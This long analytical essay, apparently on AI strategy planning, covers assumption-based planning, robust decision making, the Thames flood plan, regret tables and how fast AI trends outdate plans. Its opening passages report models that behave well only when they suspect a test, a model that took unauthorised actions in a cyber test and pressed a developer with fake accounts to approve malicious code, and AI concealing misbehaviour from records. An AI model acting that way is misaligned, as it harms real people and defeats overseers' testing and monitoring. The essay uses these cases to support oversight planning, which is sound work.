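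A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its model is unsafe. A safe model passes every test, while an unsafe model that suspects nothing fails 80 per cent of them. After one pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 per cent

Suppose an unsafe model suspects a test 96 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does. If it fails 80 per cent of the remaining tests, it fails only 3.2 per cent of all tests. One pass leaves the chance that the model is unsafe at about 49 per cent, and even ten independent passes reduce it only to 42 per cent. This is a worst case, since a real model might behave the same way whether or not it suspected a test. But the company cannot rule this case out by running more of the same tests.

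Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, AISI asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

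AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the people affected aren't real. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. The improvement is a good signpost only if training explains it, because models that behave better when they recognise a test may not do so outside one.

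Planners should therefore give more weight to results that a model could not easily fake. Success on a problem is stronger evidence of a model's abilities than failure, because a model can hide an ability but cannot fake solving a problem that is beyond it. Records of real use also help, provided the model cannot alter them. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) observes that current models are still fairly bad at concealment and left plenty of evidence in recent incidents, but it recommends treating a model's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted and protecting the recording systems as critical security equipment.

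RAND noted that the planners' own organisation is not always the best one to watch the signposts. An AI company may be tempted to accept the more comfortable explanation for a good test result. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose putting independent evaluators inside companies to test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of a model. A first pilot with OpenAI is under way.

### What the method can miss

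A large plan may rest on hundreds of assumptions. Dewar and colleagues give no maximum, but say that 2,000 is clearly too many. They suggest ranking vulnerable assumptions by risk, roughly each one's importance multiplied by its chance of failing, and starting with the highest. They also consider failures one at a time, since ten vulnerable assumptions could fail in 1,023 combinations (2¹⁰ − 1).

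This shortcut is risky for AI. A new kind of system might be far more capable than expected and also impossible for existing monitors to follow, which would break three of the table's four assumptions at once. The hedges can also fail together, since isolating a new model until testers finish is of limited use if the model can detect their tests. Robust decision making, a later method, uses computers to examine many such combinations.

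Planners may also leave out an assumption because it is awkward to discuss. The draft Army doctrine assumed that there would be a separate Army in 15 years, which few officers would want to debate in public. RAND recommends reviewing such assumptions anyway, in private if necessary. An AI company's planners might hesitate to write down that their executives will delay a profitable model when safety research falls behind, even though the third hedge in the table would be useless without that delay.

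Finally, planners cannot choose a signpost for a failure they have not imagined. RAND suggests asking outsiders what could change, because they are less likely to share the organisation's blind spots. Sometimes somebody does think of the possibility, but nobody takes it seriously. Dewar opens his book with American officers who, in 1940, rejected out of hand the idea that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. Assumption-based planning can help with such mistakes, because an event only has to be plausible for planners to consider it.

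The best hedges against events that nobody has thought of are those that work whatever the cause, such as being able to stop a model quickly. Planners also need to repeat the exercise, probably much more often than the Army did, because assumptions about AI may not last nearly as long.

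## When should a plan be tested against many futures instead of one?

In assumption-based planning, planners usually consider one failure at a time. Robust decision making, which RAND researchers began developing in the 1990s, tests plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. It suits deep uncertainty, when people do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters.

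Planners usually try to agree on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert (2025) warns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that under deep uncertainty this approach can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. Opponents of a policy can also attack the forecast without discussing whether the policy is any good. Robust decision making starts with the plans instead. Analysts look for the futures in which each plan would fail, and people who disagree about the forecast may find they can accept the same plan.

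### How robust decision making works

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, demonstrates the method by asking whether governments should rely on a carbon tax alone or also subsidise low-carbon technology.

Analysts first define the decision with the people who have to make it. They list the goals, the available actions and the uncertainties, and choose a model that connects them. In the climate example, the four strategies were to do nothing, tax, subsidise, or combine the two. The last three could change over time. The tax would rise every year but return to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy would end once a technology had clearly succeeded or failed in the market.

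The analysts then run each strategy through many futures. The climate model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly new technologies become cheaper and how much damage warming does. A computer search produced 1,611 futures that differed from one another as much as possible. All reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the mid-twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

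Next, the analysts look for the conditions in which each strategy does badly. Doing nothing and using subsidies alone were consistently worse than the other two strategies. The tax alone did best if new technologies spread easily and climate change did little damage. Otherwise the combination did better, and it was only slightly worse where the tax alone was best. In newer studies, algorithms search the results for a short description of the conditions in which a strategy fails. For example, a city's water plan might fail mainly when demand grows by more than 2 per cent a year and rainfall drops by a tenth.

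Finally, the analysts revise the strategies to address these failures and run them again. In the climate study, they also had a computer search the inputs they had not examined closely for a future that would overturn their conclusion, and it found none. This is a tougher test than running a few favourable cases, though the search could only find futures the model could represent.

In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) apply the method to water planning and climate policy. For the Colorado River, analysts identified the best package of measures for each of many futures. Their strategy started with the measures that appeared in most of these packages and postponed the rest until people could see which future was developing.

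### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

London's flood planners based their Thames Estuary 2100 plan on this kind of waiting. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in operation since the 1980s, protects central London when a storm pushes the North Sea up the river. Upgrading or replacing it would cost billions of pounds, and nobody knew how much extreme water levels would rise by 2100. The planners thought a rise of 90 centimetres most likely, but they also considered 4.2 metres because climate models did not fully represent the loss of ice sheets.

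Reeder and Ranger explain in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that the planners started with the flood defences rather than the forecast. They worked out how far the water could rise before each part of the system failed, and what London could do then. They arranged the possible measures into four main pathways and marked where London could switch between them. This approach is called adaptive pathways. The table shows one of the four pathways.

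| Rise in water level | What London would do |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Rotate the Barrier's gates further to hold back higher water, and restore high walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the Barrier and raise the defences downstream |
| More than about 2.3 m | Switch to another pathway, which in the extreme case means building a new barrage |

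The pathways separate only after a rise of more than 50 centimetres, so the planners did not have to choose one immediately. When they later reduced the extreme case from 4.2 to 2.7 metres, their near-term advice stayed the same.

They did have to work out how long London could wait. A trigger point, at which somebody must make a decision, has to leave enough time for construction:

years left to decide = (rise that requires the measure − rise so far) ÷ rise per year − years needed to build it

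Suppose London will need a new barrier once the water has risen another 40 centimetres, and that planning and building it takes 30 years. If the water rises by 8 millimetres a year, it will reach that level in 50 years, so planners have 20 years to decide. If it rises by 12 millimetres a year, it will get there in about 33 years, so they have only about 3. Planners need accurate measurements because a 50% faster rise removes most of the time they have to decide.

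According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The indicators include the condition of the defences and the number of homes behind them. The agency has kept up the monitoring, and in August 2026 it added a summary of its 15-year review.

The first full update, in 2023, brought several deadlines forward. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the deadline for choosing a long-term option for the Barrier from 2050 to 2040. The new or improved barrier must still be working by 2070, but the agency wanted more time for planning and approval. London also has to raise its upstream defences by 2050 instead of 2065. In the original plan, the agency favoured either upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits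 of all the options had become more similar, so the agency kept considering all of them, including the flood storage that planners had earlier decided against.

This shows that the agency can change its plan when the evidence changes. The harder decision will come around 2040, when a government has to commit billions of pounds to a barrier that London may not need for another 30 years. The Thames is also an unusually easy case, because most of the growing danger comes from water rising slowly enough to measure and react to. The first steps are cheap compared with the damage they prevent, since the planners estimated that even a minimal programme would return £88 for every £1 spent. Where every useful first step is expensive, planners may have to take one without knowing whether it will pay off.

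### Three strategies and four futures

Suppose a foundation is deciding how to spend its AI safety budget over the next few years. It can fund near-term work, such as better monitors for today's kind of AI, or long-term work, such as training researchers and developing theory that would apply to any kind of AI. It can also split the money between them. Transformative AI may arrive soon or late, and developers may build it with current methods or new ones.

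The table gives an invented score out of 100 for each strategy in each future, with its regret in brackets. Regret, which Shell's planners also used, is the gap between a strategy's score and the highest score in that future.

| Future | Near-term work | Long-term foundations | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, by current methods | 80 (0) | 20 (60) | 65 (15) |
| Soon, by new methods | 30 (10) | 35 (5) | 40 (0) |
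| Late, by current methods | 50 (10) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) |
| Late, by new methods | 20 (60) | 80 (0) | 60 (20) |
| **Largest regret** | **60** | **60** | **20** |

If the foundation funds only near-term work and AI arrives late by new methods, it scores 20 when it could have scored 80. It falls short by the same 60 points if it funds only long-term foundational work and AI arrives soon by current methods. The mix is never more than 20 points behind the best choice, so a planner who wants to minimize the largest regret will choose the mix.

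That rule ignores probabilities. Suppose AI has a probability *p* of arriving soon by current methods, and the other three futures are equally likely. Near-term work has a higher expected score than the mix if

80*p* + (30 + 50 + 20)(1 − *p*)/3 > 65*p* + (40 + 60 + 60)(1 − *p*)/3

This simplifies to 35*p* > 20, so *p* must exceed 4/7, or about 57 per cent. By a similar calculation, long-term foundations beat the mix only if *p* is below 10 per cent.

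The foundation's staff therefore don't have to agree on *p*, since someone who puts it at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 can both support the mix. But the threshold depends on how they spread the remaining probability. Someone certain that transformative AI will arrive soon should prefer near-term work to the mix once current methods have more than a 40 per cent chance. Much of the disagreement about nearcasting may arise because people who expect AI soon need much less confidence in current methods to justify planning around them.

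The foundation could do better still by adapting, as London does. Suppose it starts with the mix and moves money once it sees which future is coming, and that this raises its score to 75 both when AI arrives soon by current methods and when it arrives late by new ones. Its largest regret then falls from 20 to 5. That gain is realistic if AI arrives late, but if AI arrives soon, the foundation may see the signs only six months ahead, which is too late to train anyone.

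### The case for one detailed future

A strategy in such a table is only a few words long, so its score can hide serious problems with carrying it out. A single-world plan, which planners work out in detail for one assumed future, is more likely to expose them. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes this case. It argues that many AI policies fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which those policies make the world better.

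One of its examples is the advice to beat China to AGI. Anyone who writes the story has to decide what America does after winning, and the advice doesn't help with that choice. China might begin a crash programme and catch up within a year. In that year America could sabotage the programme, sell China the technology, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth.

Another example is making AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company must choose between using an AI system it does not trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision. The group accepts that liability could matter more if the main danger is people misusing AI, because courts would still be able to enforce the law.

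The group's best evidence comes from its own planning. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. Much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed its policy priorities for the present. A planner filling in a table might have given the pause a score of 70 without noticing that nobody could verify it.

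The group also asks whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests, since a government that has signed an agreement may look for ways to break it. A reader replied that some leaders act on ego or whim. That is a fair objection to using the test to predict what leaders will do, but the test is still a good way to notice when a plan depends on a rival behaving unusually well.

Lack of time is another reason to concentrate on one future, as Karnofsky argued for nearcasting. A planner can allow for this by scoring each future on how much present work would improve it, instead of on how well things would go in it. A single future may also be better for getting people to act, as it was in the Dutch backcasting projects.

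The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk of this method is anchoring on the scenario, since detail can make a future seem more likely than it is. The group therefore wants policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and it writes several scenarios with different starting points. It treats a plausible success story as necessary but not sufficient.

Planning in detail for one future and testing a plan against many suit different decisions. A company deciding who will shut down a dangerous model at night can plan for one emergency, because the same arrangements will be useful in many others. A foundation committing several years of funding needs to consider more than one future, because the best choice differs between them and it cannot recover the time. It might use a detailed story to find out what each strategy involves before comparing the strategies across several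 futures.

### AI plans that use several futures

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. According to the centre's *The future of AI*, they differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress much faster and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026. In one ending, AI is cheap and useful, and people have time to get used to it. In the other, people remove the safeguards from an openly released model, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

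The Centre for Future Generations is unusually open about how it chose these futures. Its team began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team used its own judgement and outside experts' advice to discard combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then sorted the rest into about ten groups.

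The team left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought such futures unlikely. That makes sense for finding dangers, but policymakers who used the scenarios to test a ban on open models could easily underestimate the benefits that the ban would give up.

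Scenarios also go out of date. AISI's tests of new models showed that AI progress did not level off in 2026, so planners should now give the "Plateau" scenario less weight.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from GO-Science, the British government's science office, also offers five scenarios, built from six major uncertainties. GO-Science deliberately left out any new action by the British government, so officials can add a proposed policy to each scenario and ask what would change. The scenarios overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each, so officials cannot simply give them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent.

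In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a US strategy meant to be useful whatever course AGI takes. They worry about an all-out race in which each country expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their model is the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack gave the other side less reason to launch one. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

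AGI Rideout should be a low-regret strategy if a lead in AI turns out to be temporary or hard to exploit. Regret would probably be highest if the first country to build AGI gained a decisive advantage, because the defences might fail and America would have spent money on them that could have helped it build AGI first. Frelinger and Mueller's case is strongest if resilience makes a decisive advantage less likely.

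*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience to AI accidents as a hedge. Jackson compares four futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and disruption destroy different amounts of them, and suggests that a country that gets advanced AI later could overtake the leader by managing the risks better. Suppose the leader gains 100 units of benefit a year and loses 40 to accidents, while a country that starts two years later gains 100 and loses 20. The second country would catch up eight years after the leader started, when each would have a total of 480 units. But all four futures assume that AI is very useful, so the comparison does not show whether resilience would be worthwhile if AI were disappointing.

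### Why many futures are harder to use for AI

People working on AI governance have written many scenarios and probability forecasts, but they appear to have published little or no modelling of the kind Lempert describes, which tests strategies in thousands of futures. One reason is that nobody has a simulation of AI development that others trust. The climate analysts could reject any future that failed to reproduce the second half of the twentieth century, but there is no history of transformative AI to check simulations against.

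RAND's researchers had a similar argument in 1982, when a British fleet was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Those who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the war during the voyage, which gave them about two months. The colleagues declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight from a model was worth if nobody could trust its predictions.

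Supporters of robust decision making reply that a model can improve a decision without predicting anything. In the Falklands War, Argentina's anti-ship missiles were unexpectedly effective, and the British lost a ship to them. By running a model with both weak and strong missiles, planners could have found out whether the fleet needed better defences, even if they did not know which kind it would face. This argument is good when planners have included the right factors in the model and are unsure only of their values. It is weaker for AI, because planners may leave out a factor altogether. If their model assumes that AI systems never deceive their monitors, they will not discover that a plan depends on the systems' honesty, however many times they run it. If several organisations used the same model, they would all miss this danger.

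The result can also depend on which futures are included. If the foundation leaves out the future in which AI arrives late by new methods and changes nothing else, the largest regret is 10 for near-term work and 15 for the mix, so near-term work wins.

The list of futures also affects the choice of plan when a planner who knows nothing treats every future as equally likely and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. Some people argue that this approach makes a special method for deep uncertainty unnecessary. But suppose the foundation splits "soon, by current methods" into five versions with different leading companies and the same scores. Near-term work is now the better choice in five of eight futures. Giving each future an equal chance raises *p* from 25 to 62.5 per cent, above the threshold of 57, although the foundation has learned nothing about when or how AI will arrive.

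Which strategy is most robust also depends on the definition of robustness. The mix has the smallest maximum regret, but it comes within 10 points of the best strategy in only two futures, while near-term work and long-term foundations each do so in three. A planner can at least add and remove futures, try more than one rule and report whether the answer changes.

Hedging also divides scarce effort. In the table, the mix scores higher in every future than the average of the two specialised strategies, which assumes that half the money buys more than half the benefit. This may be true for a large foundation that has already funded the best projects of each kind. It is much less likely for a team of six, since three people may be too few to finish either project.

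Suppose splitting the work reduces the mix's scores to 45, 20, 40 and 40. Its average is then about 36, compared with 45 for near-term work and 49 for long-term foundations. But its largest regret is 40, compared with 60 for each of the others, so a team following the regret rule would choose the strategy with the worst average. The team would probably do better to specialise in one future and let other teams cover the rest. Someone, most likely a large funder, would then have to check that those other teams exist.

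## How long can an AI plan treat the present as fixed?

A team that specialises in one future has to fill in all its details, and a nearcaster does so mostly by copying the present. The best reason for this is that researchers can test today's models and count today's chips, but they can't do either for 2035. Also, the sooner transformative AI comes, the less the rest of the world should have changed by then. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 each year. At that rate, a planner who copied today's figure would underestimate capacity by a factor of 2.6 if transformative AI came in one year, and by a factor of nearly 120 if it came in five.

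This calculation assumes that AI progresses at the same speed in both cases. But if transformative AI comes early because AI is already speeding up research, a great deal could change before it arrives. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. A nearcaster's description of how mathematicians worked in April would have been out of date by the end of the summer. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

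So a planner needs to know which parts of the present will last, and for how long.

### What will still be there next year

Chips already sold come closest to what Wack called predetermined elements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years. A planner can be confident that nearly all of today's chips will still be running next year, but they set only a minimum for future computing capacity. If total capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year and companies retire few chips, today's chips will provide about 38 per cent of AI computing in one year and 15 per cent in two.

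The distribution of chips among countries also changes slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If China received 20 per cent of the chips sold over the next year, its share of the total would rise only to about 16 per cent.

Data centres under construction are less certain, because companies can run out of money to finish them. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep building at that pace, they would have to borrow or use savings. Capacity could also exceed what is now being built, because a company can double a very large site in under six months. Epoch AI's records show that the Colossus 1 data centre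 grew from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025.

### What changes within months

The cost of using AI falls much faster than the stock of chips grows. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests. It fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, answering 75 per cent of the questions correctly on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall.

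At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. But costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Dangerous abilities will be new when planners first have to deal with them, so the faster rate is probably the better guide. A plan that relies on an attack being too expensive for criminals could therefore fail soon after the attack becomes possible. Bogaart and her colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

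One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that useful work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. This matters for a company hoping to hand its safety research over to AI, because checking the results may be the most expensive part.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 AI models choose research experiments. Each model worked on up to eight AI research problems, with 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip for each attempt. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code, so a model could not do well just by programming well. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the computing each model needed with what the best human expert on that problem had needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the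 experts.

The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. At the new rate, efficiency grows 16-fold in a year, which would have taken more than four and a half years at the old rate. This is the best evidence against the idea that little will change beforehand if transformative AI arrives soon, because one year can now bring as much change as several years did before.

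But the models' final scores, measured against the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A planner who worries about how quickly a company with limited chips could do research should use the 3-month figure, which reflects how much sooner models reach good results, but the 14.6-month figure is better for judging how good the research will be. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found that none had a component new to the literature. Choosing experiments is only one research skill, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested another by asking models to judge pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other humans.

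The share of research that AI does is also rising quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 23 per cent of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in March and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These percentages cannot keep doubling, so a planner should track longer tasks as agents master the shorter ones. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures what the researchers' use of agents would cost at public prices. This is a weaker measure because researchers can use more agents without getting more done.

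The table shows how long each quantity takes to change fourfold if its recent rate continues.

| Quantity | Recent rate | Time to change fourfold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' final scores on research problems | Doubles every 14.6 months | 29 months | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Doubles every 9 months | 18 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | Doubles every 7 months | 14 months | Epoch AI |
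| Capacity to run AI agents | Grows 4.6-fold a year | 11 months | Li |
| Cost of a given test score | Falls 13-fold a year | 6.5 months | Roodman and Bye |
| Models' efficiency at choosing experiments | Doubles every 3 months | 6 months | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents | Doubles every month | 2 months | Emberson |

In October, Epoch AI estimated that closed models were 6 to 7 months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download, in cybersecurity. That lead could stay the same for years while both kinds of model improve, but a planner should expect each new ability to remain exclusive to closed models for only about that long. If a closed model gains a new hacking ability in January, anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability by August. If open-weight developers followed Magma as closely as they now follow the leading companies, only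 the lower end of its 6 to 24 months of delay would be realistic. Magma could have longer if its unreleased system were far ahead of anything on sale.

### How stale does a plan become?

Suppose a plan treats a quantity as fixed at its last measured value. By the time somebody carries out the plan, the value will be wrong by a factor of

2^((age of the data + time until the plan is used) ÷ doubling time)

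If a plan uses data that are already six months old and the organisation carries it out twelve months later, the data are 18 months old by then. A quantity that doubles every three months will have doubled six times, so a plan that treated it as fixed will be wrong by a factor of 64. If it doubles every nine months, the factor is 4.

The factor of 64 is very uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn's 95 per cent range for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which gives factors from about 12 to 1,500. The error matters only if part of the plan depends on the quantity. A company's instructions for cutting off a model's internet access may work just as well after the model becomes 64 times as efficient at research.

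A planner can reduce the error by projecting the trend instead of assuming the current level will hold. If the planner assumes a doubling every three months and the true doubling time is five months, the projection after 18 months is about 5 times too high, while the unchanged figure would be 12 times too low. But a projection can also fail because the trend changes. In December 2025, a planner who trusted the trend in research efficiency, which was doubling every 14 months, would have expected 1.8-fold growth over the next year. The rate since then implies 16-fold growth.

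An outdated growth rate can also lead a planner to set the wrong deadline. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their new rate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because their problems are small and easy to score compared with research at a leading company. But the estimate still matters to a planner whose three years of preparation would finish in 2030, after the new median date.

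### How often should planners revise?

The same arithmetic gives a rule for reviewing a plan. The planner first decides how large an error the plan can tolerate. The time a quantity takes to change by that much has to cover the age of the data, the wait until the next review and the time needed to act, so

longest interval between reviews = doubling time × log₂(tolerable factor) − age of the data − time needed to act

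Suppose a company bases its security plan on an estimate of how much computing power its rivals can buy, and the plan still works if that amount changes fourfold. If the amount doubles every nine months, the estimate lasts 18 months. If the data are already three months old and new security measures take six months to put in place, the company should review the plan every nine months.

Now suppose the plan depends on how efficiently agents do research. With a doubling time of three months, a fourfold change takes six months, and the formula gives 6 − 3 − 6, or minus three months. No review schedule can fix this, because the estimate will be out of date before the company finishes acting on it. The company could instead test its own models every month and prepare its response in advance, so that acting takes a month. It could then review the plan every four months. Or it could choose measures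 that would still work after a much larger change.

This extends the reasoning Dewar and colleagues used to time hedging actions. They added that an organisation should start by the last safe date even if it has seen no warning signs, and should have the money ready. If an assumption might fail in 2000 and the response takes five years, the 1995 budget needs to cover the response. An AI company could likewise set aside staff and computing for a response it may have to begin before the evidence is clear.

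Military planners have often worked on much longer cycles. The versions of War Plan Orange that Cannon studied were four and ten years apart, and the Iraq war plan was about three years old when Bush asked for a new one. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every nine months grows 16-fold, and one that doubles every three months grows more than 4,000-fold. War Plan Orange could last longer because geography did not change and navies took years to build new ships.

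Like Shell in 1965, an AI company could plan the near term in detail and the rest in outline, but the detailed plan might cover only three or four months instead of a year. OpenAI allows up to 12 months between reviews of its governance framework. That is reasonable for assumptions about computing, since chip sales grow about 2.5-fold in that time, but too long for assumptions about research efficiency, which could change 16-fold.

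A company can give each load-bearing assumption its own review date, and review it earlier if a signpost appears. This makes more sense than rewriting the whole plan every few months, because each review takes time from the work itself and staff cannot rehearse a procedure that keeps changing.

### When is it better to start again?

Planners who amend an existing plan may anchor on the old text, but writing a new one takes longer and discards arrangements that staff already know.

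Dewar and his co-authors distinguish uncertainty about means from uncertainty about ends. If a company's goal is the same and only the best way to reach it has changed, amending the plan is usually enough. When AI monitors become 13 times cheaper, for example, the company can use them to check more of its models' work without reconsidering why it checks. If Magma's lead over its rivals shrinks from twelve months to nine, it can shorten its testing schedule. But if a government takes over Magma's project, both the goals and the people who set them may change, and an amendment by Magma's leaders would not be enough because they would no longer be in charge of carrying out the plan.

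Planners also need to start again when they cannot tell which actions depended on the failed assumption, as with plans for a single worst-case world. They may also need to start again when several assumptions fail at once. For example, no change to War Plan Orange's timetable for crossing the Pacific would have dealt with Germany.

If it is unclear whether a plan needs amending or replacing, a company could give the latest measurements to two or three people who did not work on it and ask them to list what they would do first. If their list resembles the existing plan, an amendment will probably be enough. If most of it is different, the company should write a new plan and keep only the routines that still work, such as a rehearsed procedure for halting a model.

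Planners can sometimes predict when they will need a new plan. For example, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A safety plan that relies on people to choose the experiments may need replacing by then. If the replacement takes a year to write and put into practice, work on it should begin by March 2027.

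## What happens when the actors in a plan read it?

A plan can also go out of date because people read it. If forecasters announce that transformative AI will probably arrive in 2028, companies may hurry to be first and governments may try to slow them down, and either response could change the date. Social scientists call this effect reflexivity. London's flood planners have less of this problem because what they publish doesn't affect how fast the Thames rises.

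The American sociologist Robert Merton described how a prediction can help cause or prevent the outcome it describes. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he defined such a prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money at once. A self-defeating prediction leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. Merton had suggested in 1936 that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers helped labour unions to spread, and that the unions then slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

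A forecast that prevents a disaster looks wrong afterwards. Suppose engineers say a dam has a 60 per cent chance of failing this winter, so the town repairs it and the dam holds. Residents see a large bill and an intact dam, just as they would after a false alarm. The engineers can protect themselves by publishing one probability of failure without repairs and another with them. Once the town has repaired the dam, nobody can check the first probability directly, but the repair crew can at least report how deep the cracks were.

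### Forecasts that allow for their readers

A small model shows how forecasters could take their readers into account. Suppose they publish a probability *q* that a disaster will happen, and that once people have read the forecast the probability becomes

*p* = *a* + *bq*

Here *a* is the chance of disaster if the forecasters publish a probability of zero, and *b* measures how readers respond. If *b* is positive, a higher forecast makes the disaster more likely, as with the bank. If *b* is negative, it makes the disaster less likely, as with the dam. A forecast is consistent if it is still right after people have read it, which means that *p* = *q*. Solving *q* = *a* + *bq* gives

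*q* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

The table uses *a* = 0.2.

| Published probability | Result if *b* = 0.5 | Result if *b* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 13 per cent | 27 per cent | **13 per cent** |
| 20 per cent | 30 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 40 per cent | **40 per cent** | 0 per cent |

The consistent forecast is 40 per cent in one case and about 13 per cent in the other, although *a* is the same in both. Forecasters who ignored how readers would react and published 20 per cent would be wrong in both cases.

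The consistent forecast is the most accurate one, but it may not do the most good. If *b* is −0.5, announcing a 40 per cent chance of disaster prevents it altogether, while the accurate forecast leaves a 13 per cent chance. This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. But readers who notice will stop responding to later warnings, which moves *b* towards zero.

Readers' responses can also offset each other. Suppose governments respond to a warning by regulating, which contributes −0.3 to *b*, while companies respond by racing, which contributes 0.4. The total is 0.1 and the consistent forecast is 22 per cent, close to the original 20. The warning would seem to have had almost no effect, even though both groups had changed their behaviour.

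Nobody can measure *b* for a forecast about AI, but planners can ask who will read a document and whether each reader would probably make the outcome more or less likely.

### Backcasts, briefings and war plans

Sustainability Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting* quotes Robinson's 1982 claim that backcasting reduces the tendency for results to be "rendered instantly obsolete by the response to it". A forecast of energy demand turns out wrong if people respond by using less energy, whereas a backcast has worked if people respond by taking the steps it describes.

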